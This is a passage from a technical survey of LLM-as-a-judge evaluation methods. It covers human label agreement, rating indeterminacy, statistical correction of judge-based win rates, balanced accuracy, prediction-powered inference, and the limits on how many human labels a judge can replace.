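The two datasets that Wei and colleagues used have noisier labels than MT-Bench. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the source of the TL;DR comparisons, reports that hired labelers agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time and that the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. For HH-RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports average agreement of about 63% between crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers.

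| Dataset | Who is compared | Agreement | Best possible score against one person's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, without ties | Two people | 81% | 81% to 89% |
| TL;DR | Labeler and researcher | 77% | 77% to 87% |
| TL;DR | Two researchers | 73% | 73% to 84% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworker and researcher | 63% | 63% to 76% |

The last column assumes that both people are equally reliable. This is questionable for HH-RLHF, where one person was paid per task and the other worked on the project.

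These limits affect how to interpret the GPT-4o results. Wei and colleagues' top-ranked judges had an Acc_random of about 0.74 on summaries and 0.69 on chat, so GPT-4o seems worse at judging chat. But if h is 0.84 for summaries and 0.76 for chat, the corrected accuracies are about 0.85 and 0.87, so the whole difference could come from the labels. The correction probably overstates the judges' accuracy, since pairs that confuse people are likely to confuse the judge too. Even so, a developer should not compare raw accuracies across datasets without checking human agreement on each.

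Acc_both is not directly comparable with the human figures, because a judge has to be right twice to score on a pair, while those figures come from comparing one verdict with another. GPT-4o's Acc_both of 0.67 on TL;DR therefore does not mean that it was six points worse than a researcher.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Baig and colleagues' recordings of the discussions suggest that many disagreements with the consensus, all of which have counted as errors so far, were not errors. They had Fable 5 classify 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In one discussion, one researcher preferred a simple first step and the other wanted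 something more novel. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

Experts can disagree even more when nobody filters the pairs. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 model-written proposals with proposals derived from published papers, and could declare a tie. All three agreed on only 5% to 12% of the pairs. If they had chosen at random among the three options, they would all have agreed 11% of the time.

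Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that some items have more than one reasonable label, and that forcing people to choose one hides this. Suppose everyone comparing two responses, A and B, thinks both are reasonable and picks at random. On another pair, half the people accept only A and half accept only B. Both pairs produce a 50–50 split, but everyone would accept A on the first pair and only half would on the second.

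They would instead ask people to mark every label they consider reasonable, and have the judge do the same. For each label, they would compare the share of people who marked it with the judge's probability of marking it, then average the squared differences. A judge would no longer lose credit for picking A on the first pair just because the person who labeled it happened to pick B. But it would still do badly if it marked every label on pairs where people rule one response out.

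Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices sometimes led to a worse judge than a method that considers all the answers a person would accept. In the most extreme case, the judge performed 31% worse. The method requires new labels, because old forced choices don't record which other answers a person would have accepted. TASTE instead drops pairs with similar scores, which gives clearer labels but leaves out the close choices that researchers also have to make.

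A developer who has only forced choices can still separate firm disagreement from indecision. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had models choose what a research project should do next, and compared the models' choices with the future work the project's authors had proposed. They report how often a model sides with the project's authors, how often it consistently prefers something else, and how often its choice is unstable, without treating the project authors' choice as correct. More runs can help with unstable choices, but when a model consistently prefers something else, a person has to read the proposals and decide whether the model is mistaken or has a defensible view.

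## From verdicts to win rates: correcting for the judge's errors

A developer comparing a new model with an old one mostly wants to know how often people prefer the new one, but the win rate computed from a judge's verdicts may favor the wrong model. If people label a small sample of the pairs of responses, the developer can measure the judge's errors and correct the win rate for them. The correction takes one line of algebra, but with many current judges the result is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

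### How a judge creates a false winner

Sensitivity is the probability that the judge picks the new model's response when people do. Specificity is the probability that it picks the old model's response when people do. Suppose sensitivity is 0.80, specificity is 0.70, and people are evenly split over 1,000 pairs:

| | Judge picks new | Judge picks old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer new | 400 | 100 | 500 |
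| People prefer old | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The judge gives the new model a win rate of 0.55, although people have no overall preference. In general:

observed win rate = true win rate × sensitivity + (1 − true win rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true win rate gives:

true win rate = (observed win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.55 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.25/0.50 = 0.50.

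If sensitivity and specificity both equal 1 − q, this becomes (observed − q)/(1 − 2q), the earlier correction for flipping noise. Given enough pairs, equal error rates don't change which model wins, but unequal error rates can. The judge in the example would give a win rate above 50% to any new model that people prefer more than 40% of the time.

Length bias is one likely cause of unequal error rates. If the new model writes longer responses, a judge that favors length will have high sensitivity and low specificity. Showing every pair in both orders doesn't correct this, because swapping the order doesn't change which response is longer.

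Sensitivity and specificity already include random flips and order effects, so the developer shouldn't correct for those separately. But the developer must run the judge on the labeled pairs exactly as on the rest, with the same template, orders and number of runs. The formula also treats the human labels as correct.

### A confidence interval for the corrected win rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. They add a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in its win rate. Write t for the corrected win rate, p for the observed one, n for the number of judged pairs without labels, and m_new and m_old for the numbers of labeled pairs on which people preferred each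 model. The standard error is approximately:

√( p(1 − p)/n + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m_new + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m_old ) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Their interval also includes slight adjustments for small samples. If the developer in the example has 1,000 judged pairs and another 200 with human labels, split evenly, the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.64. The raw interval, which ignores the judge's errors, runs from 0.52 to 0.58, and the developer would wrongly conclude from it that the new model is better.

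In their main simulation, Lee and colleagues used a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test items and 200 labels. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 1, with 10,000 repetitions each. The raw interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the two kinds of error nearly canceled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at all 21 rates.

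Even when a judge agrees closely with people, significance tests on its raw scores can give false positives. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, these tests gave the most false positives when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a small bias is easier to detect when there is less noise.

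Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often each of six older models beat randomly chosen opponents. They used 10% of the pairs to measure the judge's errors and the rest to estimate win rates, and repeated this with 100 random splits. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models. With other judges, they checked how often the estimated win rates put all six models in the right order:

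| Judge | Pairs used to measure errors | Right order, raw win rates | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With few labels, the correction made GPT-4.1's ranking worse, because the raw ranking was already mostly right and the estimated error rates added noise. An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate in any one evaluation.

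### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should choose judges by J because it measures how much of a real difference survives the judge's errors:

observed difference = J × true difference

In the example, J is 0.5, so raising the true win rate from 0.50 to 0.60 would raise the observed one only from 0.55 to 0.60. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

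Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy can rank judges differently when one label is rare. In one case, 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the safe responses, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy. The simulation drew error rates evenly from 0 to 1, so half the judges were worse than guessing, and the advantage may differ among judges that developers would seriously consider.

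They limit their argument to judges that assess one response at a time, and write that accuracy is suitable for pairwise comparisons because the labels are balanced. The labels "A" and "B" are balanced when the order is random, but "new" and "old" are not if people prefer one model more often. If people prefer the new model on 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks it has an accuracy of 0.80 and a J of 0. Balanced accuracy is therefore also useful for pairwise comparisons when one model wins most of them.

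Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) doesn't show the imbalance between error rates that creates false winners. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.55 has the same J as one with 0.75 for both. If two models are equally good, the first judge gives a win rate of 0.70 and the second 0.50. A developer who compares many models with the same baseline can tolerate this bias if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them, because the ranking doesn't change. For a single comparison, the developer needs to see both sensitivity and specificity.

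### When human labels alone do better

The correction divides by J, so the uncertainty in the corrected win rate grows rapidly as sensitivity + specificity approaches 1. At exactly 1, the judge's verdicts are unrelated to people's preferences and the formula divides by zero.

Simply averaging the developer's 200 human labels, without using the judge, would have given an interval of about 0.43 to 0.57, half as wide as the corrected one. Even an unlimited number of judged pairs would have narrowed the corrected interval only to about 0.38 to 0.62, because the judge's error rates would still have been estimated from only 200 labels.

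Lee and colleagues worked out when their method beats human labels alone. For two equally good models and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both rates must exceed about 0.854. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

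A different method avoids most of this problem. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Its tuned version, PPI++, is:

estimate = human win rate on labeled pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on unlabeled pairs − judge's win rate on labeled pairs)

If the labeled sample happens to contain unusually many pairs on which the judge favors the new model, the adjustment lowers the estimate. The developer sets λ to minimize the estimate's variance. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the average of the human labels.

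This table compares the methods for two equally good models, with 200 labels and unlimited judged pairs:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Lee and colleagues' correction | Human labels alone | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | ± 0.05 | ± 0.07 | ± 0.04 |
| 0.75 | ± 0.12 | ± 0.07 | ± 0.06 |
| 0.60 | ± 0.34 | ± 0.07 | ± 0.07 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned version of prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction for any imperfect judge that beats chance. They also tested the methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and labels for a tenth of the pairs. The correction gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which are nearly useless for a number between 0 and 1, while PPI++ gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

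But each sample had only 41 to 49 labels. The usual formula for a simple average gives an interval about 0.25 wide with that many labels, so the judges seem to have added nothing at this sample size.

### Error rates borrowed from another comparison

Unlike PPI++, the correction can reuse old labels. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can have a higher variance, but show that it remains unbiased when the true rate differs between the labeled and unlabeled data. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. A developer could therefore measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every later model.

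This works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is doubtful for pairwise comparisons. Judges make more errors on close pairs, so replacing a weak opponent with a strong one should change both rates.

Chen and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4o-mini suggest how much they can change:

| Claude Opus 4 against | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of people preferring Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
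| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.523 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.496 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.451 |

If these rates were exact, the judge would give Claude a win rate of about 0.62 against Qwen3-235B. Correcting that with the error rates from the Gemini 2.5 Flash comparison would raise it to 0.84, although the true figure is 0.451. Each rate comes from only about 20 to 30 labels, so some of the variation is due to chance, but a developer with that few labels would face the same problem.

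*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind with larger samples. Two judges marked single answers to biology questions without seeing the final answer letter. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. In Mistral's raw scores, Gemma trailed by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++, using labels for both models, correctly placed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

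Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with a confidence interval, and not sharing error rates between models whose J values clearly differ. This check would have caught the biology error but not a smaller one in math. In math, the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still produced a clear winner between two models whose accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. Collecting new labels is safer when the comparison is close.

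### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much any unbiased method could gain from a judge. They assume that people label a random sample and that both labels and verdicts are binary. The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the two. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most:

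1 / (1 − ρ²)

PPI++ reaches this limit in theory. ρ² is provably at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Even the best possible method then helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. This result is meant for new models that are better than any available judge.

That condition often fails in a pairwise comparison, where the evaluated model's "success" is its win rate. Two similar models each win about half the time, and a decent judge agrees with people more often than that. The formula for the gain still applies, however. With a true win rate of 50% and equal error rates, ρ is 2 × accuracy − 1:

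| Judge's accuracy | Each human label is worth at most |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.04 labels |
| 70% | 1.19 labels |
| 75% | 1.33 labels |
| 80% | 1.56 labels |
| 85% | 1.96 labels |
| 90% | 2.78 labels |
| 95% | 5.26 labels |

The gain passes two at an accuracy of 85.4%, which is also where Lee and colleagues' correction starts to beat human labels alone. Both thresholds occur at ρ² = 0.5. With unlimited verdicts, the variance of the corrected estimate is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of the human average, so it is lower only when ρ² exceeds 0.5.

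Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench and found it was below two for all six models, though sometimes close. Newer judges do not clearly exceed two on human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement on MT-Bench, excluding ties, would make each label worth about 1.95 labels used without a judge. Its 96.4% on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, would make each label worth about seven. Dorner and colleagues expect such larger savings where judging is much easier than doing the task.

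They also found that a judge is more useful when it reports a probability instead of a firm choice. On multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B consistently increased the savings, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. In a pairwise comparison, a developer could similarly record the share of runs across both orders that favor the new model, instead of reducing the runs to one verdict.

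Arawjo (2026) suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. If the two models are similar and the judge's error rates are equal, those values correspond to accuracies of about 82% and 72%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to calculate how many human ratings are needed to detect a difference of a given size, and recommends collecting more of them on the kinds of items where the judge predicts people poorly.

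Estimating a win rate with a judge can still take hundreds of human labels. Without a judge, estimating a win rate near 50% to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 labels. With PPI++ and unlimited verdicts, it would take about 800 if the judge is 75% accurate and 385 if it is 90% accurate.
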